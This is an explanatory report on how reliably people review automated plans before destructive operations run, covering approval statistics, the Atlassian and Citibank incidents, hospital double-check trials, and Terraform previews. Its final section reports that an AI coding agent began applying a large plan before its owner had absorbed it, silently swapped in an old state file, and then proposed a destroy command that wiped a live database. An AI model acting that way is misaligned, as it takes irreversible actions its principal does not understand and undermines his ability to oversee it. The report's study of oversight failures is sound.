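# How reliably people review automated plans for destructive operations before they run

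## What an approval gate does and how its reliability is measured

An approval gate pauses an automated process before an operation until a person, the approver, approves or rejects it. Organisations often place these gates before destructive operations, which delete, replace or overwrite something and are hard or impossible to undo. Banks hold large payments until a second employee releases them, many hospitals have a second nurse check certain drugs, and software companies hold back changes to their servers until an engineer approves them. Approval gates are now also common in AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let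 users approve or reject individual operations as they come up.

Suppose an automated job searches a company's storage every Sunday night for folders that nobody has opened in a year, lists them and waits for approval. On Monday, an administrator gets a message about 412 folders, with one button to approve deleting them and another to reject it. If she approves, the job deletes the folders, whether or not she has opened the list.

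Commercial tools work similarly. CodePipeline, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), moves new software through successive stages towards release, and an engineer can add a gate at any stage. According to AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, the run stops if the approver rejects it or doesn't answer within seven days. A destructive operation behind the gate therefore runs only if someone approves it, so the danger is a mistaken approval. Whoever sets up the gate can attach a link to review and comments for the approver, but both are optional, so a working gate may give the approver nothing to read.

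### What the person is asked to approve

An approval gate can cover as little as a single command. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files. This kind of prompt shows the text of the command, and the approver has to work out its effect. A command to delete the directory "data" looks the same whether it will run in a scratch folder or on a company's main server.

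In code review, the reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines an author has removed and added. The edit has no effect until somebody runs or deploys the changed file, so the reviewer has to predict what it will do.

A preview does part of this work for her, since it lists expected effects. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, sets up and alters cloud infrastructure according to configuration files. Before it changes anything it can read the current state of the existing servers and databases, compare the configuration with that state, and list the changes that would bring the two into line; HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out the steps. CloudFormation, the equivalent from AWS, offers a preview so that people can see whether an update would delete or replace anything critical, and AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* adds that nothing happens until someone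 executes it. (AWS calls this preview a change set. In code review the same phrase means a group of edits submitted together.)

Approvers may also have to review whole plans. An automated planner, which may be a deployment tool or an AI agent, proposes a sequence of actions, and the approver has to judge the order of the steps and their combined effect as well as each step alone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with agents that run computer networks, models the material for such a review as a bundle: the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks it has to pass, a schedule for trying it on a small part of the system first, the triggers and steps for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence. It also warns that such a bundle does not by itself ensure a good approval decision.

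Among the things people approve, a safety case is the furthest from any particular command. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The approver examines the reasoning for defects, such as a conclusion that does not follow or a test result from a different version of the system.

### Catch rate, false rejection rate and base rate

The same quantities describe the approver's performance whatever the object under review. The catch rate, h, is the share of harmful requests that she rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of harmless requests that she rejects. The base rate, p, is the share of all requests that are harmful. An administrator who refuses a harmless deletion because she would rather do it next week still adds to f, so "false" does not imply blame.

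Out of N requests, Np are harmful and N(1 − p) are harmless. The approver lets through a share 1 − h of the harmful ones and a share 1 − f of the harmless ones. Hence:

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

harmful requests that pass = N · p · (1 − h)

A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a person who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the catch rate, f is the false rejection rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal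 curve. Suppose one approver catches 50% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 3% of harmless ones, while a colleague catches 80% and wrongly rejects 15%. Both have a d′ of about 1.88, so they are equally good at telling the requests apart, and the colleague catches more harmful requests only because he rejects requests more readily.

Published figures do not always follow this convention. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of people who receive recommendations from an AI system, counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, so its false alarm rate corresponds to 1 − h. It also counts only cases in which the person's own first decision differed from the recommendation. This differs from the situation of an approver who has formed no view before the request arrives.

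### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Most organisations know none of these quantities. Their logs record the approval rate, but a high rate does not by itself show that nobody is checking the requests. For example, suppose several different approvers could each review the same 10,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful (p = 0.2%).

| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Harmful requests that pass |
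|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 100% | 3% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Catches half | 50% | 3% | 96.9% | 10 |
| Catches none | 0% | 3% | 97.0% | 20 |
| Rejects 3% at random, without reading | 3% | 3% | 97.0% | about 19 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

The approver who catches nothing has an approval rate only a fifth of a percentage point higher than the perfect approver's. In the formula, with f and p fixed, lowering h from 1 to 0 raises the approval rate by exactly p, which is tiny. A rise in the false rejection rate from 3.0% to 3.2% would hide the whole difference. Chance could also hide it, because if each harmless request has an independent 3% chance of rejection, the number of false rejections in a batch of this size has a standard deviation of about 17, and the two approvers differ by only 20 rejections.

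A high approval rate therefore doesn't show by itself that people approve without reading. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and infers that reflexive clicking is widespread, while granting that most prompts are probably safe. The conclusion may well be true, but it needs other evidence.

The approval rate becomes informative once harmful requests are common enough. Rejections of harmful requests cannot outnumber all rejections, so h can be at most (1 − approval rate) / p. At an approval rate of 97%, this limits h only when p is above 3%. Suppose the same 10,000 actions arrive as 250 plans of 40 actions each, with the 20 harmful actions in 20 different plans. The base rate per plan is then 8%, and an approval rate of 97% would mean that the approver catches at most 37.5% of the harmful plans. Rates for single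 commands and rates for whole plans are therefore not directly comparable, even when the underlying work is identical.

The base rate also depends on which requests the designers send to the gate. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which a language model decides which actions need a person's consent, under instructions to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful and to err on the side of caution. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that block dangerous actions outright, then rules that approve low-risk actions automatically, and leaving the rest to a person. If the second filter removes 9,000 harmless requests from the example, the approver faces 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and p rises tenfold to 2%. But if that filter also approves five of the harmful requests by mistake, those five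 operations run even when the approver catches the other 15 and has a catch rate of 100% at the gate. Rules that block the most obvious dangers also leave the approver with subtler ones, which may well lower h.

Incident reports do not supply the missing number either, because they record only some of the harmful requests that passed. Five incidents could mean that the approver caught 15 of 20 harmful requests or none of five. To estimate h, somebody must know which requests were harmful, including those the approver stopped, usually by planting them. Even then, the estimate is imprecise when there are few harmful requests. A catch rate of 50% measured on 20 of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

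Regulators have run into the same difficulty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check for it. An auditor can go through a checklist that covers, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Researchers can also watch overseers at work and test whether they detect wrong outputs, and only this method yields anything like a catch rate. Checklists take few resources but may certify oversight that does not work. Tests take many more, and their results may not carry over to another setting.

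A catch rate only partly measures an approval gate's benefit. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The formulas above give every harmful request equal weight, so an approver who stops nineteen deletions of minor files but lets through the deletion of the customer database has a catch rate of 95%.

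### Four ways a gate fails

Quite different failures can let a harmful request through, but the log records each of them as the same click on "approve".

The approver may not have read the request. The administrator in the example has approved the Sunday list forty weeks running, and in the forty-first she approves it without opening it. Habituation is the weakening of attention to a message that a person has seen many times. AI agents can easily cause it, since Wang and colleagues report that a single programming task can set off dozens of prompts. They still rate approval during operation as a strong security guarantee, because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent. That seems too generous, since the gate guarantees only that somebody answered. How much protection this gives depends on h, and they themselves describe users who have turned into "OK-button machines". Some set-ups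 don't even require a click. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing Terraform a saved plan file counts as approval, so the tool carries out the plan without a prompt, even if a script passed the file.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking, can produce the same result without any repetition. An approver may read even the first list line by line and still assume it is correct because software produced it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who rely too heavily on automated outputs may miss the erroneous ones.

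Careful reading doesn't help if the text omits what matters. For example, the list of folders may give names and sizes but not the fact that the payroll program reads one of them every January. CloudFormation's preview labels each row "Add", "Modify" or "Remove", but AWS's *View a change set for a CloudFormation stack* mentions in a note that a modification can cause the resource to be replaced, which for a database may mean losing its data. Terraform has an option that makes previews faster by skipping the comparison with the real infrastructure, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. In the extreme case, a harmful request and a harmless one look identical. Any reader, however diligent or well trained, must then reject both at the same rate, so h = f and sensitivity is zero.

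An approver can understand every line of a complete, accurate preview and still be wrong about which system it describes. She might see "finance-archive", mistake it for the copy her department retired last spring, and approve the deletion of the live one. Terraform users can keep several environments, such as one for testing and one for customers, under the same configuration and choose between them by setting a variable in the command-line session. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that people easily forget the variable is set and apply changes to the wrong environment.

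Gaube and colleagues draw a similar division from monitoring theory. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The first requirement is not met if the text omits something, the second if the overseer is inattentive, and the third if the overseer is mistaken about the reference.

None of this covers the case in which the approver judges correctly but something else then runs. Suppose that on Monday afternoon, after the administrator has checked the list but before the job resumes, a colleague moves this year's contracts into one of the 412 folders. The job deletes the folder by name, so the contracts are deleted too. The same problem can occur in Terraform when a team reviews one preview and a later run computes a new plan. HashiCorp warns that if the infrastructure has changed in between, Terraform may apply changes that nobody had the chance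 to review. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a similar problem in code review, where someone adds unapproved content to a proposal after its approval, and advises dismissing approvals that new edits have made out of date.

Tying an approval to the exact plan reviewed prevents a different plan from running under that approval. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later execute that file. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time, because applying any plan makes the others out of date. According to HashiCorp's *modes and options*, its hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the recorded state of the infrastructure changes before anyone confirms the plan. If approvals are not tied to specific plans, a test that counts how many harmful requests approvers reject will not detect a harmful change made after approval, because the approvers never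 see the changed version.

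## Whether a second person catches the error: Atlassian, Citibank and hospital double checks

To reduce mistaken approvals, an organisation can require a second approver. If either approver can stop a request, a harmful one passes only when both miss it. How much the second approver helps therefore depends on how often both miss the same harmful requests.

Let m be the share of harmful requests that he misses (1 − h in the earlier notation) and q the share of those that she then misses as well. Hence:

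share of harmful requests that pass both = m · q

If two approvers would each miss half of the 20 harmful requests in the earlier example on their own, the first lets 10 through. If the second approver's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second misses half of those 10, so five of the 20 requests (25%) pass both reviews. If the second approver instead misses nine of those 10, nine requests (45%) pass, and the second review stops only one request that the first missed.

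An organisation that tests its approvers separately could not tell which of these situations it is in. An approver who repeats nine of her colleague's ten misses may miss only one of the ten requests he caught, so her own catch rate is still 50%. Multiplying the two individual miss rates gives 25% in both situations, so the organisation would have to test the pair together to find that 45% of the requests get past both approvers.

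A second approver also adds false rejections. If each approver independently rejects 3% of harmless requests, the pair rejects 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. Out of 9,980 harmless requests, the pair would wrongly reject about 590, compared with about 300 for one approver. The second approver would stop five more harmful requests if their misses are independent, and one more if the second also misses nine in ten of the harmful requests that the first missed.

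"Independent" has two meanings here. An independent check is a second check that someone makes without knowing the first person's result. Two checks are statistically independent if the second person is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first person missed it. Checking separately does not guarantee statistical independence, because two people who read the same misleading document will tend to make the same mistake.

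### Atlassian's deletion of 883 customer sites

Atlassian sells workplace software such as the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. On 5 April 2022 its engineers ran a script that deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. A site contains all the Atlassian products a customer uses under one address. Atlassian's post-incident review (2022) is detailed enough to follow the error through each check.

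Atlassian had acquired an add-on called Insight – Asset Management and built its functions into one of its own products. It then wanted to remove the old standalone app from the sites that still had it. One team requested the deletion and another carried it out with an existing script, which needed the identifier of each installed copy of the app. After a misunderstanding between the teams, the requesting team instead supplied the identifiers of the sites where the app was installed.

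The script sent these identifiers to an API, an interface through which one program gives instructions to another. The API deleted an app when given an app identifier and a whole site when given a site identifier, without warning which kind of deletion was about to happen.

Other engineers had reviewed the script under Atlassian's standard process. They focused on which API endpoint the script called and how, and both were correct. The process did not include looking up the identifiers to see whether they belonged to apps or to sites. Nobody could have found the error by reading only the code, because the same lines delete an app or a site depending on the identifier they receive.

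The engineers had also tested the script in staging, a copy of the system that holds no customer data. The identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not show what they referred to.

The script then ran on 30 real sites, removing the app from all of them and changing nothing else. But someone had collected the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding, and they were genuine app identifiers. The run was good evidence that the code worked, but it didn't test whether the next list was correct. Even so, an engineer who saw 30 clean deletions would naturally have become more confident about the rest.

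The next run lasted from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC. The script worked through the list in order, averaging 38 sites a minute. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46. If the pace was steady, about 300 sites were gone by then and well over 500 were still intact. Nobody stopped the script. Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm, because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and staff did not connect the ticket with the script until 08:53.

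Peer review, staging and the trial run provided no check against this error, because none of them involved comparing the identifiers on the second list with what the requesting team wanted to delete. One person looking up a sample of five identifiers from that list would have had a better chance of finding it.

The engineers may also have run the script in the wrong mode. It could mark an item for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently. Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, wrote during the outage that the engineers had used both the wrong list and the wrong execution mode, in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* quotes his explanation that the recoverable mode was for everyday work and permanent deletion was for compliance. The later post-incident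 review does not mention the mode. If the reviewers could see the mode in what they approved, they missed an error well within their remit, since it concerned how the script called the API. If an engineer chose the mode only when starting the run, the reviewers had no opportunity to catch the error.

### Soft deletion as a remedy

Atlassian had backups, and most customers lost no more than five minutes of data, but some waited 14 days for their sites to be restored. The company could restore one deleted site, but it had no procedure for restoring hundreds at once, and each of its databases also held the data of customers whose sites were still running. The engineers' first method created new sites with new identifiers and took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch. Their second method reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. The deletion had also removed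 the contact details of site administrators, so Atlassian at first could not reach many of the affected customers, and most of them could not use the normal support form.

Atlassian's main remedy was to require soft deletion everywhere. A soft delete hides an item or marks it as deleted but keeps the data for a set period before erasing it. The company also promised to test every operation of this kind on its own sites first, to extend it to customers in stages, and to test the restoration before running the deletion. It blocked bulk deletion of sites until these changes were in place.

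Atlassian said in its first progress report that its engineers had begun to implement designs for soft and delayed deletion, and that it had cut the number of services with permission to delete sites. In its second report, looking ahead to 2023, Atlassian announced a feature called Site Delayed Deletion, which would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users would not be able to open the site during that time, but its administrators would see a notice and could ask for the site to be restored.

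Soft deletion makes reviewers' misses less harmful, though it doesn't help them catch more errors in the script. It also adds another checker, the customer, who knows that she still needs her site when the reviewers do not. In Atlassian's April 2022 incident, a customer noticed the problem eight minutes into the run. If the sites had first been suspended for 14 days, her ticket would have come early enough to save the data, although she would still have lost access for a while.

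The protection is weaker for customers who rarely log in. Atlassian describes a significant portion of the affected sites as inactive, free or small, and their owners could easily go two weeks without logging in. Soft deletion also has to be compulsory, because if Viswanath's account is right, a recoverable mode already existed in April 2022 and the engineers ran the permanent one.

The run on 30 sites was in effect the first stage of a staged rollout. Staging would also have limited the damage only if each later stage had been just as small and someone had inspected the result before continuing. If the engineers had worked through the second list 30 sites at a time, pausing after each batch, the first batch would have deleted at most 30 sites.

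### Citibank's payment to the Revlon lenders

The Atlassian reviewers never examined the part of the request that was wrong. At Citibank, in August 2020, three people looked at the relevant entry before approving a payment. The payment was as hard to reverse as a deletion, because a bank cannot simply take money back once it has reached other people's accounts.

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), the bank had instructions to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion of debt, most of it not due for another three years. The federal district court that later heard the dispute explained in its findings how the payment went wrong.

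The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to carry out the restructuring. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank. This required entering the wash account in three fields on the payment screen, "principal", "front" and "fund", all of which were listed in the bank's manual.

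Citibank's "six-eye" approval procedure involved three people. An employee of an outside contractor entered the payment, filling in only the "principal" field. Another of the contractor's employees checked it and saw nothing wrong, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the wash account. The court found that all three mistakenly believed the one field was enough. Their belief was a reasonable guess from the labels.

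Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't include the amount. It would also have appeared if all three fields had been correct, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so it gave the checker no sign of the error. He continued, and the bank sent almost $894 million, more than a hundred times the intended sum.

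If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, the approvers could have compared it with the $7.8 million in the instructions, even if none of them knew what "front" and "fund" meant. With the actual screen, they had to remember a rule in the manual to catch the error. Nobody has tested how these approvers would have responded to seeing the total.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. The district court ruled for those lenders in 2021, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, 28 months after the transfer (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

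The Citibank case is a clear example of q close to 1. Each approver could have stopped the payment, but they all held the belief that made it look right, and anyone else who held that belief would probably have approved it too.

Shared beliefs also limit how much additional approvers help. Suppose that four in nine harmful requests look correct to every approver because they all have the same information and misunderstanding, and that each approver independently misses one in ten of the rest. A single approver then misses 50% of all harmful requests and a pair misses 45%, as in the dependent case above. A third approver reduces this to 44.5%, and adding more can never bring it below 44.4%. If the approvers' errors were fully independent, a third approver would reduce the share from 25% to 12.5%.

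### How hospital double checks work in practice

Hospital studies provide better evidence than incidents do of how often two people miss the same error, because researchers have watched nurses check each other's work and planted errors for them to find.

In a double check, a second nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives the medicine. The check is independent only if the second nurse works from the patient's chart without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second some of what to expect, for example by saying "this is five milligrams of morphine, can you confirm?"

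Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) discusses a case in which one nurse picked up the wrong vial and a colleague confirmed it. The colleague had joined partway through the task, was working the same shift under the same workload, and was looking at the same vial. Whatever had misled the first nurse could also mislead her, so there was no basis for multiplying their error rates to estimate how often both would miss a mistake. The commentary cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues as direct evidence that such checks are typical.

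Westbrook and colleagues studied a children's hospital in Sydney over 22 weeks in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each child received and how the nurses checked it, but did not see the medication charts. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the records with the charts. Apart from wrong timing, the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error.

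Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained, with a flow chart, that the nurses must not tell each other what they expected. The nurses made independent checks for 36 of these doses (1.0%) and primed checks for 3,296 (92.5%). For the remaining 6.5%, they made an incomplete check or none.

The double checks had no detectable effect on errors. The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a value below 1 means fewer errors with a double check. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly either.

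This result is limited as evidence about approval gates. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double check, so the confidence interval still allows for a useful reduction in errors. Nurses may also have had particular reasons for skipping the check. The researchers could not estimate the effect of independence, because only 36 checks were independent. Nurses almost never checked independently even though a rule required it, and the primed checks they did instead made no measurable difference.

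A hospital's records would hardly have revealed this, since two nurses sign in either case. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* also warns that a documented check does not mean the second nurse checked independently or with active thought. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the difficulty of finding a second nurse.

Policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to make one for 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with the voluntary check and 37 per 100 without it, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent. Puzzlingly, then, primed checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to make them, but not when policy required them.

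One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and the second nurse looks at that point. Consistent with this, nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, so calmer conditions could account for part of the difference despite the statistical adjustment. The voluntary checks also concerned lower-risk medicines, so it isn't clear that a voluntary system would work as well for dangerous ones.

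### Trials with planted errors

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality, and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks prevent more errors than single checks. An older comparison, summarised in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Double checks avoided about one error in every 1,160 doses, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

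Simulations with planted errors allow a more direct test. In one such simulation, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) identified errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). The result favours double checks, but only nine pairs identified errors in total, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs failed to do so. In some of those, the second nurse made matters worse by reassuring a colleague who had voiced a justified concern.

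A larger randomised simulation trial, published in 2026, compared single checks with independent double checks. It had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who worked in pairs over 41 sessions. Each pair worked under both conditions, in random order, with medicines that contained planted errors. The trial included 640 opportunities to detect an error. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-check figures and shows what pairs would catch if the two nurses' misses were statistically independent.

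| Nurses | Catch rate, single check | Catch rate, independent double check | Expected with statistical independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

This is the best evidence that independent checks can help. With a double check, experienced nurses' catch rate was almost 20 percentage points higher, just below the calculated figure. Early-career nurses showed no improvement. Their catch rate was 67% with the double check and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

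Across all nurses, double checks let through 22.3% of the planted errors and single checks let through 33.7%. If the first nurse in a pair was as good as a nurse working alone, the second nurse missed about two thirds of the errors the first had missed (22.3 / 33.7). If their misses had been statistically independent, the second nurse would have missed only about one third of them. Part of this overlap would occur even if the nurses had no influence on each other, because some errors are harder to see than others and both nurses would tend to miss the hard ones.

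But individual nurses caught fewer errors when they worked in pairs, which may reflect social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, members of the research team report that nurses in general were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. Even if each nurse does worse in a pair, the pair can still catch more errors than one nurse alone, because the second nurse catches some of the errors that the first misses.

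Whether the second approver makes up for all of it depends on both m and q. For example, an approver who misses 50% of harmful requests when working alone might miss 60% because he knows a colleague will check after him. If she then misses 85% of the harmful requests he approves, 51% of all harmful requests pass, slightly more than with one approver.

Experiments outside hospitals show that this can happen. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two aviation studies in which crews of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. It also describes experiments with a simulated chemical plant in which each person verified fewer of an automated system's decisions when they had a partner. In one of these experiments, the two partners together verified only about as many different decisions as one person did alone. These tasks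 are more like approving a machine's proposal than drug checks are, although the partners worked at the same time rather than one after the other.

The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) goes further, arguing that redundancy theory comes from purely technical systems and that nothing in theory or the literature supports applying it to people. The warning about multiplication is sound, since a second checker, unlike a spare pump, may put in less effort because someone else is also checking. The broader claim does not fit the later trial, in which experienced nurses benefited greatly from an independent colleague. The trial's researchers have some reason to oppose universal double checks, but their case rests on the uneven benefit and the added time, about five minutes for each set of medicines. In the Sydney hospital, the checking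 nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double check, and Westbrook and colleagues put the total at about 133 nurse-hours a day.

### What the second person has to check

Even an attentive second person may overlook an error or never check the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses or doctors had made while ordering or preparing a drug and that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but did not recognise it. In the other 15, the check presumably never reached that step. A longer checklist might help with those 15, but it would do little for the 14, where the nurses needed a way to tell that a familiar-looking value was wrong.

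A second person can catch an error in a proposal by working out the expected result from another source and comparing the two. A second nurse can calculate a drug dose herself from the child's weight and the prescription before comparing her figure with the syringe. At Citibank, an approver could have asked for the total that would leave the bank and compared it with the $7.8 million in the payment instruction. At Atlassian, a reviewer could have looked up each identifier and compared the result with the request to remove an app.

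This does not make her misses statistically independent of her colleague's, since both may rely on the same faulty prescription or mistaken request, but it does remove the overlap that comes from reading the same entry with the same expectation. Choosing a second person with different knowledge may also help, since even two readers of the same safety case can find different defects. But a colleague from the same team who receives the finished proposal with the message "looks fine to me, can you approve?" is in much the same position as the nurse who hears the drug's name before she looks at the vial.

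## A Terraform destroy command that an owner let an AI agent run

Atlassian's reviewers reviewed the code for a deletion without seeing which sites it would delete. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for building cloud infrastructure from text files, can list the affected objects before it runs anything. But the approver has to know which system the list describes, and in February 2026 an experienced Terraform user got that wrong.

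### How Terraform computes a preview

An engineer writes configuration files that describe the servers, databases and networks she wants. Terraform keeps a separate state file, which records the real objects it manages and the configuration entry each one belongs to. To preview changes, it reads the state file, fetches those objects' current settings from the cloud provider, and compares the result with the configuration.

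If an entry appears only in the configuration, Terraform proposes to create the object. If an object appears only in the state file, Terraform proposes to delete it. If the object is in both but the settings differ, Terraform proposes a change. The provider can change some settings on a running object, but others require a replacement, which means Terraform has to delete the object and create a new one.

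The following invented preview, in a shortened form of Terraform's layout, contains one dangerous item:

```
# aws_autoscaling_group.web will be updated in-place
    ~ max_size          = 4 -> 6

# aws_cloudwatch_log_group.web will be updated in-place
    ~ retention_in_days = 30 -> 90

# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

# aws_lb.web will be updated in-place
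    ~ idle_timeout      = 60 -> 120

# aws_route53_record.status will be created
    + name              = "status"

# aws_sns_topic.alerts will be created
    + name              = "alerts"

Plan: 3 to add, 3 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The engineer wanted to encrypt the orders database, which sounds like a safety improvement. Terraform would do it by deleting the database and creating an empty, encrypted one. The plan shows this only in the phrases "must be replaced" and "forces replacement". The count on the last line includes the replacement as one addition and one deletion, without naming the database. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the count also includes one object to destroy, but that object is only a randomly generated name. An approver who reads only the last line can't tell the two cases apart.

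The comparison also depends on having the right state file, which contains only the resources that Terraform has recorded. Howard (2022), in *Terraform*, writes that the state details all the infrastructure resources currently present, but a server missing from the file is left out of the comparison. If the file is empty, Terraform proposes to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running.

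The command `terraform destroy` proposes to delete every object recorded in the current state file, rather than looking for differences. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that Terraform's basic commands need a prepared working folder and act only on the currently selected workspace. The same command can therefore delete a test server or a whole company's infrastructure, depending on the state file in use.

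### The loss at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, covers Terraform in his teaching. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), describes how he lost the platform's database on the evening of 26 February, and he adds details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

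He was using the coding agent Claude Code to help move a second website to AWS. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added the new site to the Terraform configuration that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Grigorev was also working on a new computer. He thought the state file was in shared online storage, but it was on his old machine. At about ten o'clock the agent computed a plan to create around a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. He told Rootly that the agent was already applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates of the platform's infrastructure.

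Grigorev told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer, which included the real state file. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could tell old resources from new ones. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one.

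The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command. The contents of the state file show that the argument would have been sound a little earlier but no longer was.

| Moment | What the state file described | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
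|---|---|---|
| Before the agent applied the first plan | Nothing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped it | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live course platform | The live course platform |

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup at 2 a.m. every night. He then found that deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots, which he had not known could happen.

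Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. While he waited, he had to consider that the records of older courses might be gone for good. Support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

### What he approved, and whether he read a preview

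Retellings differ on how much Grigorev approved. Rootly's summary of the interview mentions his "approval to run destroy", which could mean he answered a permission prompt. Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, writes that Grigorev "allowed" the agent to run the command. In both of his own accounts, Grigorev says he didn't stop it.

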